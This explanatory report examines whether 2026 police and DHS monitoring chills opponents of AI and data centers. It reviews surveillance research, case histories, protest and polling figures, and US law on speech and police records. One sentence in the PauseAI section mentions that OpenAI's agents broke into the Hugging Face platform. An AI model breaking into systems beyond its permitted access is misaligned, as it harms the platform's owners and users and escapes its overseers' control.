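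Marthews and Tucker repeated the analysis for the same date in 2012, when nothing had happened, and found no effect, so the time of year can't explain the result. It also held when they controlled for the amount of news coverage. But Google publishes only a relative index, so the number of lost searches is unknown, and even the terms from the DHS list scored only 1.62 out of 5 for trouble with the government. The estimate also differs between versions of the study, and Penney quotes 5% from another version. The Cato Institute's *The Surveillance State's First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical* reports that the final version covered the United States and 40 trading partners, and that Tucker was skeptical at first.

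Surveillance that deters people from reading about a subject may not deter them from protesting. Someone who is put off searching for "dirty bomb" gives up very little, and she may still turn up to fight a building next to her house. Researchers study searches and clicks largely because they can measure them. In a later review, *The impact of online surveillance on behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2017) point out that digital surveillance is much easier to study empirically than older methods such as informants. Little of the research therefore concerns the people whom informants and undercover officers have watched.

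### Experiments on speaking up

In an autumn 2013 survey by PEN, the American writers' organization, 28% of the more than 520 writers who responded said they had censored themselves because of the disclosures. Members who were worried about surveillance may have been more likely to reply.

An experiment can avoid that problem by choosing at random who gets a reminder of surveillance. Wayne State University's *Professor Elizabeth Stoycheff dissects how online government surveillance affects social media* describes a study in which Stoycheff, a journalism professor, did this with about 250 people. She built on the spiral of silence, a theory that people who think they are in the minority keep their views to themselves, which makes the minority seem even smaller than it is. Participants saw an invented Facebook post about American airstrikes on the Islamic State and said whether they would comment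 on it. The reminder made those who thought most Americans disagreed with them less willing to comment.

The effect was clearest among those who accepted surveillance as necessary, perhaps because people who distrust the government had long since decided how much they were willing to say online. Stoycheff tested a single topic and measured what people said they would do. Her result also concerns views that people believe are unpopular, so it is hard to apply to opposition to data centers, since seven in ten Americans oppose having one nearby.

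Two large studies published in 2026 measured the effect. For *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, Karpa (2026) surveyed 5,025 people in Kazakhstan in November 2023, less than two years after security forces crushed mass protests there in January 2022. Participants who read a reminder that the government might be able to access their online activity were 3.3 percentage points less likely to answer sensitive political questions. The effect was 6.1 points among regular consumers of foreign media, compared with 0.9 for everyone else. Karpa thinks this is because well-informed people have a better sense of which topics are dangerous.

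He assured another group that encryption would keep their answers confidential, but this made no detectable difference. A police spokesperson's promise to respect peaceful advocacy might also do little to reassure people, though US residents have better reasons to believe an official than residents of Kazakhstan do.

The other study, *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, took place in a democracy. Festic, Büchi and colleagues followed 827 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland for six weeks. They contacted each person up to 19 times, each time randomly choosing how much the person would read about data collection by companies and governments. After stronger reminders of this data collection, people felt less comfortable searching for information, giving opinions and disclosing personal details online than the same people did after weaker ones. But people who had received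 more reminders overall were not reliably less comfortable than people who had received fewer.

People pull back for a while when something reminds them of surveillance, but there is no firm evidence that repeated reminders make them more timid over time. Festic and colleagues measured people's comfort rather than their behavior, on everyday subjects such as health, religion and dating as well as politics. Women, older people and less educated people were less comfortable to begin with, but the reminders didn't affect them more than they affected others.

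Festic and colleagues also list earlier studies, several of which found little or no effect. After Germany passed a law against online hate speech, researchers examined more than 7 million Facebook comments and saw a slight rise in deletions for two months but no other sign of self-censorship. In Austria, teaching 500 students about data collection did not significantly change their behavior. Journals tend to prefer striking results, so other null findings may have gone unpublished.

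### When the police really were watching

Starting in 2011, the Associated Press revealed that New York City police had sent informants and plainclothes officers into mosques, cafes and student groups, without evidence that most of the people there had done anything wrong. *Mapping Muslims*, a 2013 report by three civil rights groups, drew on 57 interviews with Muslims in the city. Some said they had stopped going to their mosque or avoided talking about politics in public. Student leaders discouraged political discussion at their own meetings, and people wondered whether eager newcomers were informants.

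The civil rights groups opposed the program and did not choose interviewees at random, so the interviews can't show how common these reactions were. They do show how surveillance damages a group from within, which the Wikipedia figures can't. A congregation that suspects every stranger can't easily recruit, and friends who suspect each other stop talking. O'Neal (2015) reviewed research on surveillance after September 2001 for the Brennan Center and concluded that people consistently change their behavior when they know about surveillance, and that certain groups had substantially changed how they work and live.

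Schneier on Security's *Chilling Effects* argues that fear produces conformity as well as silence, with people saying what they think the authorities want to hear. If a student group replaces a debate on foreign policy with a bake sale, an outsider counting its meetings would notice no change.

### Backlash

People who learn that someone is watching them may also get angry. Daymude and colleagues leave this out of their model, in which nobody's wish to dissent ever grows and an authority's opponents can at best hold firm. Psychologists have long known that people can react this way. In 1975, White and Zimbardo discussed reactance, the urge to defend a freedom when somebody threatens it, in what may have been the first study to use the term "chilling effect" in this way.

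There is good evidence from places much harsher than Pennsylvania that repression can quiet some people and make others more outspoken. In a 2020 study, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Alexandra Siegel found that prominent critics imprisoned in Saudi Arabia became quieter after their release. Their followers on Twitter became more outspoken, and some criticized the royal family directly. Karpa cites research with a similar result on blocked websites. People learned to get around the block and became more interested in what was behind it.

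Hong Kong is the most interesting case for AI's critics because it began with fear. A 2024 study interviewed the same 504 residents before and after a strict national security law and found no direct chilling effect on what they expressed on Facebook. Opponents of the government feared the law more than others did, and people who feared it took more care over their privacy and became more politically active. Daymude and colleagues report that other researchers found the reverse on Twitter, where Hong Kong users deleted old posts, restricted their accounts and moved away from sensitive subjects. Both findings could be true if people removed or hid what strangers could see but kept expressing themselves among friends.

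Surveillance seems to affect street protests in a similar way. *When Visibility Becomes a Liability*, an analysis from the Austrian foreign policy institute oiip, compares recent protests in Turkey, Serbia and Georgia. Protesters hid their faces, split into smaller groups and chose more carefully when to be seen. The protests continued, but they relied increasingly on younger people, while people with more to lose dropped out or found safer ways to help. A crowd of the same size could therefore contain fewer parents, civil servants and immigrants.

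### What tips people one way or the other

No study has varied all the likely causes at once, so any explanation of why people respond with fear or anger is partly guesswork. The size of the expected punishment probably matters most. People back away from prison sentences and informants more than from reports, but they also get angry more easily about a prison sentence than about a memo. The Saudi study shows that a severe punishment can silence its target while provoking people around him.

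People are more likely to keep speaking under surveillance if they know that others agree with them. Stoycheff's participants went quiet when they felt outnumbered, and someone who has just seen 300 neighbors boo a developer doesn't feel outnumbered. Whether the target looks innocent to outsiders probably also matters. News that police read homeowners' complaints invites ridicule, but news that they read posts by people who have set fire to equipment may not.

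The timing of resistance could also matter. Daymude and colleagues simulated an authority that starts with a moderate policy and adjusts it in small steps, keeping whatever leaves it better off. In one run with 100,000 people, it first became more tolerant, because punishing so many was a heavy burden. Later it tightened the rules little by little, and the most outspoken people dissented slightly less each time until a cascade of self-censorship had begun. How easily an authority could do this depended heavily on whether people had been willing to take punishment early on. This supports complaining loudly about the first bulletin, but the simulation had no courts, elections or newspapers, so it can't show how much difference that would make in Pennsylvania.

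### Pennsylvania, 2010

Pennsylvania had a similar case in 2010, when the state's homeland security office was paying a private company, the Institute of Terrorism Research and Response, more than $100,000 for regular bulletins about possible threats. The bulletins included opponents of fracking, the high-pressure method of extracting gas from shale, and listed ordinary events such as public hearings and a showing of the documentary *Gasland*. The office sent the bulletins to gas companies as well as to police.

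The arrangement ended because one bulletin reached an activist, who posted it online. James Powers, the head of the office, had written to her believing she was on the industry's side, and said he wanted to support the gas companies without "feeding those groups fomenting dissent" against them. Governor Ed Rendell said he was appalled, ended the contract and made the apology that The Intercept recalls. Powers resigned within weeks.

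Opponents of fracking kept organizing for years, and in 2021 the commission that manages the Delaware River banned fracking throughout the river's basin, including part of eastern Pennsylvania. They lost in most of the rest of the state, which became the country's second-largest producer of natural gas. It is hard to blame the bulletins for that, because the industry had money, jobs to offer and the support of governors from both parties. Nobody seems to have counted how many people stopped going to meetings after September 2010, so we can say only that exposure embarrassed the state and didn't destroy the movement.

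Karen Feridun, who expects activists to get louder, took part in that campaign and stayed involved. A reporter in 2026 would have a much harder time finding someone who quietly gave up in 2010.

### Atlanta, 2021 to 2025

In Atlanta the authorities did much more than write reports. Residents and activists had campaigned since 2021 against a $90 million police training center that they called Cop City. Some camped in the forest where the city planned to build it, and some damaged the property of companies connected with the project. The climate news site Drilled reported in 2023 what DHS analysts had been telling police about the campaigners.

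In a January 2023 report, DHS counted 20 actions by suspected domestic violent extremists and nine other crimes related to the campaign. It said the actions included assaults, arson and tree spiking. The Brennan Center tried to identify the 13 incidents outside Georgia and matched eight to news reports or activists' statements. All eight were vandalism. In one, someone jammed bank card readers in Philadelphia with superglue and pieces of plastic, and DHS marked the incident on a chart with a picture of a bomb. DHS also described "anti-law enforcement sentiment" and criticism of environmental damage as extremist narratives, much as the Philadelphia center later treated criticism of utility bills as an indicator. In the fine print, it said Americans who merely voiced the same opinions should be presumed to be exercising their First Amendment rights.

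On 18 January 2023, police shot and killed Manuel Paez Terán, one of the people camping in the forest. They said Terán had fired first, and nobody except the police saw it happen. Two days later, DHS warned that the death was prompting calls for violence against officers around the country. Georgia prosecutors later charged more than 40 people with domestic terrorism, and police arrested the operators of a bail fund. A grand jury then indicted 61 people under a racketeering law meant for organized crime.

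This case has a documented link between intelligence reports and arrests, which nobody has found in the data center cases. In affidavits supporting the terrorism charges, Georgia officers wrote that DHS had classified the movement as domestic violent extremists. DHS repeatedly denied this, but before the charges its reports had used the term for opponents of the police training center. Spencer Reynolds, then at the Brennan Center, warned that such reports lead police to exaggerate a danger and then make "unjustifiably aggressive arrests". He later moved to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, where he criticized the 2026 documents.

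The crackdown divided the movement more than it silenced it. The forest camp ended, and people facing long prison terms had good reason to avoid attention. But in June 2023, after months of terrorism charges and days after the arrests at the bail fund, hundreds of people spoke against the project at a city council meeting that lasted into the next morning. That summer, organizers collected about 116,000 signatures for a referendum. The city refused to verify them while it fought the petition in court, and no vote took place. The training center opened in 2025. That September, a judge said he would throw out the racketeering charges because Georgia's attorney general lacked the authority to bring them.

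Events in Atlanta could be read as evidence of a chilling effect, because the forest emptied, or of a backlash, because people signed a petition. Camping in front of bulldozers was risky, so people turned to the petition, which was safe to sign. They still lost, more because the city was determined to build than because anyone stayed silent.

### Which findings fit opponents of AI?

Most data center opponents who know about the monitoring learned of it from the news, as Wikipedia's readers did in 2013, and few have any sign that an analyst has noticed them personally. Unlike the people in these studies, they hold a popular view, they often know one another, and many are defending their own homes. These differences should make them harder to frighten than someone looking up dirty bombs out of curiosity. The Swiss results suggest that any discomfort from the headlines would fade unless new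 headlines or a police visit renewed it.

The averages will hide people who face greater risk. An immigrant without citizenship, a county employee or a teacher whose contract is up for renewal can lose far more by appearing in a police report than a retired farmer can. In Turkey, Serbia and Georgia, the protesters with the most to lose pulled back. Arrests at public meetings probably frighten these people more than any bulletin does, since they have now seen on video that a person can be arrested for clapping.

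Stoycheff's experiment suggests that reminders of surveillance quiet people most when they feel outnumbered, which puts AI risk advocates in a weaker position. Many Americans are uneasy about AI, but fewer would say in public that it may soon kill everyone. Karpa's results also suggest that the advocates are vulnerable, because well-informed people reacted more strongly and they follow AI news closely. But people who join a hunger strike or block a door have already accepted much larger risks than being mentioned in a bulletin. The New York interviews would apply to these activists if the police placed informants in their groups, but no published document shows that this has happened. Informants could easily damage a small group that relies on welcoming strangers to an open chat server.

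If surveillance does chill AI's critics, the studies suggest the effect will mostly be slight and hard to see. One woman might delete a meme about sabotage but still go to a hearing. Her neighbor, who is waiting for a green card, might avoid signing anything and tell her friends she was busy. Attendance at the hearing could stay the same in both cases.

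## Did activism against AI shrink after the documents came out?

Opposition to AI and data centers grew on most measures in the six months after the 2026 documents became public. The main exception is a count of blocked projects, which fell, probably for reasons unrelated to the documents. But nobody collected any of these figures to measure fear of the police, and some people could have stopped speaking out while the totals rose.

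### Polls on either side of May

The best-known poll can't show a change, because its interviews ended before the documents came out. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* dates them to 2 to 18 March 2026. It found that 71% of respondents opposed a local AI data center, including 48% who were strongly opposed. Gallup had never asked the question before. Klippenstein described the poll as being from May, but that was when it was published, not when it was conducted. Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026) covered the results on 14 May, 12 days before WIRED's article.

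A better comparison comes from two University of Pennsylvania surveys that happened to ask about local data centers before and after the disclosures. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that opposition among adult citizens rose from 49% in February and March to 61% between 16 June and 19 July, while support fell from 21% to 14%. Other views of AI hardly changed, and in both surveys about two-thirds thought the government had done too little to regulate it.

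Gallup found 71% opposition in March and Annenberg found 61% in the summer, but this doesn't necessarily mean opposition fell, because the two pollsters offered different answers. Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed a data center, and a quarter of them did. Gallup's results for and against add up to 98%.

Americans were evidently still willing to tell a pollster that they didn't want a data center, but they can do that privately, without a neighbor or a police officer finding out. Fortune (2026) reported an advisory firm's finding that only 8% of opponents live near a data center, so most also have no local public hearing to avoid.

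### 142 protests, some of them tiny

On 18 July, less than two months after WIRED's article, opponents of data centers held their first coordinated national protest. The organizer was Humans First, a group co-founded by Amy Kremer, who had helped lead the conservative Tea Party movement. A month earlier, the group had told Axios that it had rallies set for at least 13 locations (Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026)). On the eve of the protest it had at least 125, seven of them in Pennsylvania, where the Philadelphia police had produced their bulletin (The Straits Times' *US data centre protests go national as backlash grows* (2026)). In the end, there were 142 protests in 42 states.

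Nobody knows how many people came. The Daily Signal's *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* (2026) reports that Humans First had no national count, and that local organizers told Reuters turnout was lower than they expected in Atlanta and some rural areas. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Data center protest held at Georgia Capitol as part of nationwide demonstration* (2026) reports that about a dozen people stood on the Capitol steps. In Kenilworth, New Jersey, dozens turned out in heavy rain and wildfire smoke, and The New Republic's *The Data Center Protests Looked Typical. They Were Anything But* describes them as defiant. The national total would be about 2,100 if the 142 protests averaged 15 people each, and about 7,100 if they averaged 50.

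Fear might explain the low turnout in Atlanta, especially given how harshly Georgia treated opponents of the police training center, but the July heat or poor publicity might explain it equally well. This was the first national protest, so there is no earlier crowd to compare it with.

At least some newcomers were not put off. Eva Cardona, 31, one of the Texas organizers, had never been an activist before and gave Reuters her name. In Atlanta, Debra Davis told a television reporter about the data center planned for the land behind her home. But reporters can only interview people who turn up, so these two cases are not evidence about people who stayed home.

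### Why did the number of blocked projects fall?

Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects worth about $130 billion from January to March 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). That was roughly as much as in all of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) reports 45 projects and $68 billion for April to June. The number of opposition groups more than doubled to 833 in the first quarter, then rose slightly to 843 in the second.

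These are the only national figures that resemble a chilling effect, but the timing doesn't fit. WIRED published on 26 May, after 55 of the second quarter's 91 days had passed, and county boards that rejected projects in June had usually been hearing from angry residents for months. Some decline was also likely because the first quarter was a record, and after such rapid growth there may have been few disputed projects left without a group opposing them.

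Towns and states had also begun to restrict data centers before any developer proposed one, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). If the new rules deter a developer from applying, opponents have got what they wanted, but the number of blocked projects doesn't rise. The figures for July to September would be a fairer test of the documents' effect, but they would also leave out these deterred projects.

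### The November ballots

By CNBC's count, 41 local measures on data centers were on the ballot in ten states on 3 November 2026, and voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them. Capital B reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

These results are good evidence of what voters in those places want, but poor evidence of whether people are afraid of being watched. A woman who won't speak at a hearing because a police analyst might write down her remarks can still vote in secret. Campaigning exposes people more, because they have to knock on doors, put up signs and, where residents rather than officials get a measure onto the ballot, sign their names to a petition. A drop in volunteers or signatures would be better evidence of fear than the vote, but nobody has published a before-and-after comparison.

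A majority of the country may well be critical of AI models now, as Boguslaw wrote in November, judging by the midterm results. But 41 local votes about buildings aren't enough to establish that.

### Who joined PauseAI?

Sign-ups to PauseAI grew most sharply. Weekly sign-ups doubled to about 100 after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. They reached 681 in the week when researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. These figures come from an early October Guardian article, reposted by the Argentine website Formosa Deportiva. *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji*, on the Croatian news site srednja.hr, gives the same figures and credits The Guardian.

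If 100 sign-ups a week was double the old rate, PauseAI had been getting about 50. The Guardian gives no separate figure for June, when any immediate reaction to the documents would have shown up. Sign-ups could have dropped by a third that month and recovered by August without changing these figures.

PauseAI's figures are also worldwide totals for a federation with groups in 17 countries, and in its best week it was organizing protests in Paris, London and Berlin. The Guardian's other examples are mostly British. Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a charity that campaigns against data centers in the countryside, grew its list of supporters from 400 to 4,000. People in Scotland have little reason to worry about a bulletin from the Philadelphia police, so the charity's growth is almost no evidence of whether Americans are afraid.

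Street protest in London was growing before the disclosures. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people at a march on 28 February, which Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* called the biggest AI protest yet in the UK. In the autumn, hundreds rallied outside Palantir's London headquarters, a crowd that may have been about the same size.

The American evidence on AI risk advocates and other critics of the AI companies is mostly anecdotal. In the summer, The Wall Street Journal described young people leaving their careers to join think tanks, nonprofits and protest groups in the Bay Area, according to Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'*. On 23 September, a week after the Justice Department's warning about foreign agents, students interrupted an Nvidia executive at a climate event in New York. The Indian Express' *Student protesters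 confront NVIDIA executive over AI’s climate impact* reports that the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group, then shared videos of the protest. Activists demonstrated at Nasdaq's headquarters in November against Anthropic's stock market listing, and Pho named and pictured the hunger striker outside its offices in December. These people weren't hiding, but there aren't many of them, and no one has published monthly membership figures for an American group.

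### Other reasons to join

People had many new reasons to protest that were unrelated to the police. Wholesale power on PJM, the country's largest grid, cost 76% more in the first quarter of 2026 than a year before, according to International Business Times Australia's *AI Data Center Protests Spread Across 42 States* (2026). PJM serves both Philadelphia and Northern Virginia, so many of the residents with the most reason to worry about local police analysts also saw some of the sharpest increases in electricity costs.

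Opponents were also winning, which tends to attract more people. By the middle of 2026 more than 69 jurisdictions had passed bans or moratoriums. On 14 July, four days before the national protest, New York's governor ordered a one-year pause in environmental permits for the largest data centers. People more worried about AI itself had new reasons for concern in the Hugging Face break-in, Coxon's resignation and, in the autumn, President Trump's announcement that he wanted AI companies to police themselves.

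Any of these could have hidden a modest chilling effect. They also make it hard to tell whether the documents caused a backlash. Activists did get louder, as Karen Feridun had promised, but they might have done so anyway. Kremer, for instance, said the July protests happened because people had woken up to find a "monstrosity" planned for their community.

A fall in activism would be just as hard to interpret. By late September, an activist might have been more worried by Trump's post about "Traitors", the Justice Department's talk of prison, or a video of someone being dragged out of a meeting than by the Philadelphia bulletin.

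### The people missing from the totals

Suppose 100 people attend a county hearing on a data center in April. At another hearing in September, 60 new people come because their electric bills have risen, but 10 of the original 100 stay away because they have read about the Philadelphia bulletin. The clerk counts 150 people and the local newspaper reports a record crowd, even though fear has kept away a tenth of those who came in April.

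Those ten are probably not a random sample, since noncitizens and public employees have more to lose than most people. So do people with security clearances, who are common in Northern Virginia and have to answer questions about any links to terrorist organizations in their background checks. A cautious engineer who has seen the phrase "anti-tech violent extremism" might decide not to sign a petition, even though signing one isn't such a link.

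Two of the best measures of opposition almost entirely exclude noncitizens. Annenberg surveyed only citizens, and only citizens can vote, with rare local exceptions. If every noncitizen who opposed a data center had stopped speaking out in June, neither the poll nor the ballots would have shown it.

Lexington Institute's *On the Ground at the “National” Day of Protests Against Data Centers* reports that an observer counted at most 12 to 15 people at the July protest in Charles Town, West Virginia, nearly all of them senior citizens. Yet Annenberg found that 70% of adults under 30 opposed a local data center, compared with 57% of those 65 and older. Retired people have more free time and often make up much of the audience at local political events, which may explain the crowd's age. A chilling effect could also explain it, because retired people have no employer to upset, but without a count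 from Charles Town before May, the simpler explanation is better.

### Has anyone said they were silenced?

As of early December 2026, there is no direct public evidence that the documents silenced any critic of AI. No pollster has published a survey on whether Americans are afraid to speak about AI or data centers. No group is known to have canceled a meeting, moved its discussions to encrypted channels or lost a donor because of the disclosures. Nobody has said publicly, even anonymously, that they stopped going to hearings for this reason.

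The closest survey evidence comes from Annenberg's question about privacy. Only 6% of respondents expected AI to be good for personal privacy and data security, and 69% expected it to be bad, the worst rating of 13 subjects. Those answers may reflect some worry about government surveillance, but people who mistrust AI with their data haven't necessarily changed what they say in public. Feridun's remark that the monitoring had increased activists' fear of wider surveillance is more relevant, though she was describing people who were continuing their activism.

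The lack of testimony from people who gave up activism out of fear counts somewhat against a large effect. Journalists and civil liberties groups have had six months and a strong motive to find a teacher or an engineer who quit. If thousands had quit, one of them would probably have talked by now, at least under a false name. The silence doesn't prove that nobody was frightened, because frightened people have good reason to avoid reporters, and a few dozen could easily have quit unnoticed.

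### What a test would need

A simple before-and-after survey is no longer possible, because nobody seems to have asked Americans before May whether they would speak at a data center hearing. Researchers could still run an experiment with people who live near a proposed data center. Half of them, chosen at random, would read an accurate account of the Philadelphia bulletin, and the other half would read an equally long article about data centers that doesn't mention the police. Everyone would then say whether they were willing to speak at a hearing. Electricity prices and alarming news about AI would affect both groups alike, so any difference beyond chance would come from the article about the bulletin.

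The experiment would have to be large. Suppose 30% of the people who read the ordinary article are willing to speak, and reading about the bulletin lowers that to 25%. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which they call power, and accept a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there is none. The number of people needed in each group is then

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ (0.30 − 0.25)² ≈ 1,250

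The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 to the 80% power. The second bracket reflects how much the answers would vary by chance, and the last bracket is the size of the drop. Since the drop is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

That makes 2,500 people in total, nearly twice as many as Annenberg surveyed in the summer. If Annenberg's 1,320 people were split in half, researchers could reliably detect only drops of about seven points or more. To detect a drop of 3.3 points, the average effect Karpa found in Kazakhstan, they would need about 2,900 people in each group.

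Even a sample of 2,500 people would be too small to study those with the most to lose. If 8% were noncitizens, each of the two groups would include 100 of them, and their willingness to speak would have to fall from 30% to about 14% for researchers to detect the change reliably. Researchers would have to recruit noncitizens, public employees and people with security clearances separately, and some of the most frightened would presumably refuse to take part.

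People also don't always do what they tell a researcher they will. A stronger experiment would invite every participant to send the county a real comment under their own name, and count how many did. The researchers should also ask who had already heard about the documents, because anyone scared off in June would be equally quiet in either group.

Researchers could also use public records, since many towns list the speakers at each hearing in their minutes. They could check how many people who spoke about a data center in the spring came back in the fall, and compare that share with the share for people who spoke about schools or parking. This would show whether speakers had dropped out even if the crowd stayed the same size. But residents also stop coming when a project is approved or withdrawn, or when they get tired of sitting through meetings, so someone would have to phone the missing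 speakers and ask why they stopped. The call itself could alarm frightened residents, because it would show them that a stranger had a list of people who had spoken against the data center.

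## What protection does the law give to activists who are watched?

American law protects what activists say much better than it protects them from being watched. Its free speech rules are among the strongest in the world, and they make it hard for a prosecutor to punish someone for an angry post about a data center. Much weaker rules apply to an analyst who only reads the post, copies it into a bulletin and sends it to other departments, and several of them don't cover the offices that wrote the 2026 documents.

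### When does angry speech become a crime?

The First Amendment doesn't protect incitement or threats, but the Supreme Court defines both narrowly. In Brandenburg v. Ohio (1969), it overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had talked at a rally about taking revenge on the government. The Court held that a state can punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speaker intends to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. In Hess v. Indiana (1973), it protected an antiwar protester who had said, as police cleared a street, that the crowd would take it later, because "later" was too indefinite to be incitement.

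A threat is a serious statement that the speaker means to commit unlawful violence, not a joke or an exaggeration. Counterman v. Colorado (2023) concerned a man who had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met. The Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must show the speaker was at least reckless, meaning he knew others could take his words as threatening violence and sent them anyway. They don't have to show that he planned to carry out the threat.

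One post in the Philadelphia bulletin is almost certainly protected, even though it sounds like incitement. According to The Intercept, the writer on the anti-capitalist blog told readers to "smash the screens" and added, "The time is now, the day is here, ATTACK! ATTACK! ATTACK!" The writer named no target, and people read a blog at different times and mostly alone, so it is hard to see how a prosecutor could show that anyone was likely to break something because of the post. The same words might not be protected if somebody shouted them through a megaphone to a crowd with hammers outside a data center.

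A post in the Capitol Police note is a closer case. According to Klippenstein, the user wrote, "You can be damn sure there are thousands more rounds where this comes from," and then predicted violence if "you" keep voting for data centers. The rounds are probably a reference to the shots fired at Ron Gibson's door. A threat can be unlawful even if it is conditional, and a writer who knew about the shooting would almost certainly have known how a councilman would take this. But the user wrote about what "we will all" do and, as quoted, addressed no particular official. In Watts v. United States (1969), a young man had told a rally that if the Army gave him a rifle, he wanted President Johnson in his sights. The Court held that his statement was protected because it was crude political exaggeration.

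The Capitol Police didn't consider the post an actionable threat, which seems right for a message to the general public. If the user had sent it to Gibson the week after the shooting, a prosecutor would have had a much stronger case. The other user, who called it "logical" to threaten politicians, was recommending threats rather than making one, so Brandenburg would apply. Nothing quoted comes close to meeting its test.

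Most of the warning signs the Philadelphia analysts listed aren't close to either line. The law plainly protects complaining about a utility bill. It also protects calling for a political boycott, as the Court held in NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware (1982), which involved Black residents of a Mississippi county who had boycotted white merchants.

Brandenburg and Counterman limit when the government can punish speech, but neither decision stops an officer from reading a public post or attending a town hall. No general rule requires police to suspect a crime before they look at what anyone can see.

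### What may police write down and keep?

The strictest rule for fusion centers is a Justice Department regulation, 28 CFR Part 23. It covers criminal intelligence databases that several agencies share and certain federal grants fund, and fusion centers have generally adopted it in their privacy policies. A center may keep intelligence about a person only if it has reasonable suspicion, meaning enough facts for a trained officer to believe there is a "reasonable possibility" that the person is involved in a definable criminal activity. The regulation also forbids keeping information about the political views or activities of a person or group unless it relates directly to a crime they are reasonably suspected of. Centers must review what they keep and delete it after five years unless it is still valid.

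Under that rule, no center could put a resident into such a database for telling a hearing that her bill was too high. But the analysts in Philadelphia wrote about a trend, and a bulletin that quotes an unnamed user and predicts more protests may never lead to a database entry about anyone. Part 23 therefore does little to restrain such a bulletin, even though it may lead other departments to treat everyone at the next protest with more suspicion.

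Suspicious activity reports have a looser standard. Spencer Reynolds complained to WIRED that officers issue them "under permissive standards", Android Authority reported. To share a report nationally as one about possible terrorism, an analyst must find that the behavior is "reasonably indicative" of planning for terrorism or another crime, which doesn't require reasonable suspicion of a particular person. The national guidance says that photography and observation are generally protected and shouldn't be reported without facts that make them suspicious. An officer who remembers only the words "observation" and "photography" from the Northern Virginia center's list could easily overlook this limit.

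In 2004, security guards in Boston told James Prigoff, a professional photographer, to stop photographing a famous painted gas tank. Months later, a counterterrorism officer came to his home in California to ask about it. He and four other men sued over the reporting standard, arguing that the government should have required reasonable suspicion. In Gill v. Department of Justice (2019), the federal appeals court for the western states ruled against them. The decision doesn't bind courts in Virginia, but a resident reported there for photographing a data center would have to persuade a judge to disagree with it.

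The Privacy Act of 1974 also limits what federal agencies can record about activists. Congress passed it after the exposure of illegal government spying, including the FBI's COINTELPRO campaign against civil rights and antiwar activists, according to Common Dreams. The act bars an agency from keeping a record of how someone exercises First Amendment rights unless a statute or the person authorizes it, or the record is pertinent to an authorized law enforcement activity. The law enforcement exception is broad, and judges disagree about whether an agency can keep a record once it no longer has a law enforcement reason to do so. In 2019 an appeals court ordered the FBI to delete a 2004 memo about the editor of Antiwar.com because the bureau no longer had such a reason, but the appeals court in Washington, D.C., has allowed agencies to keep a record that was justified when they made it.

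The Privacy Act protects only citizens and permanent residents, so an engineer on a work visa can't use it. It also doesn't cover state and local police, who wrote most of the 2026 documents. The Act applies to executive agencies but not to Congress, so it doesn't cover the Capitol Police either.

DHS's intelligence office has its own guidelines, and the version it adopted in 2017 forbids staff to collect information for the sole purpose of monitoring First Amendment activity. The word "sole" weakens this rule, because an analyst who reads an image board for threats and records opinions along the way has another purpose. The guidelines bind DHS officers stationed in fusion centers but not the local analysts who work alongside them.

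Internal rules are also easier to withdraw than laws. In March 2026, government lawyers told a court that a 2019 DHS memo prohibited agents from targeting people for exercising their First Amendment rights. The department's website listed the memo as archived, with a warning on its cover page that it might not reflect current policy. Mother Jones (2026) reported that the lawyers left the cover page out of what they gave the court.

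New York's police have the most detailed rules. In 1971, activists including the lawyer Barbara Handschu sued over the department's files on political groups. The settlement produced the Handschu guidelines, which a federal court can enforce. Judges loosened them after September 2001, and they became stricter again in 2017 after lawsuits over the surveillance of Muslims. Police need specific, factual information suggesting possible unlawful activity to open even a preliminary inquiry into political activity, and a civilian sits on the committee that reviews these cases. Officers can attend public events, but they can't keep what they learn there unless it relates to potential crime or terrorism.

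The guidelines probably allowed the forecast about "anti-tech violent extremist activity." They let the department research general topics online and write assessments for planning, as long as officers don't look up individuals this way. An analyst could therefore predict unrest over AI without suspecting anyone, but would need more than a general prediction to open an inquiry into Stop AI.

| Who wrote the document | Main rules on collecting | What they leave open |
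|---|---|---|
| New York police bureau | Handschu guidelines | General research and forecasts that name nobody |
| Fusion centers in Philadelphia, Western Pennsylvania and Northern Virginia | Part 23, the standard for suspicious activity reports, their own privacy policies | Bulletins about trends, and reports that fall short of reasonable suspicion |
| Capitol Police | The Constitution and internal policy | Part 23, the Privacy Act and DHS's guidelines do not apply |
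| DHS analysts whose image board report the Philadelphia center cited | Privacy Act, DHS guidelines | Collection with a law enforcement or security purpose |

### Why is it hard to sue?

A federal court will hear a claim that the police broke one of these rules only if the plaintiff has standing. This means that the plaintiff has suffered, or is about to suffer, a real injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy.

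The Supreme Court applied this to surveillance in Laird v. Tatum (1972). After the riots of the late 1960s, the Army had gathered information on civilian protests, much of it from newspapers and from agents at public meetings, and circulated it to military posts around the country. The activists who sued said the program discouraged people from speaking. The Court threw out the case by five votes to four, ruling that a "subjective 'chill'" was not enough and that the plaintiffs needed to show specific harm, present or threatened.

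Most data center opponents are in a very similar position. Suppose a woman reads about the Philadelphia bulletin and stops going to hearings. She has lost something valuable, but under Laird a judge would probably say she silenced herself. In Clapper v. Amnesty International (2013), the Court added that people can't create standing by spending money to avoid surveillance they merely fear. A group that paid for a secure chat system because of the 2026 documents couldn't claim that expense as its injury.

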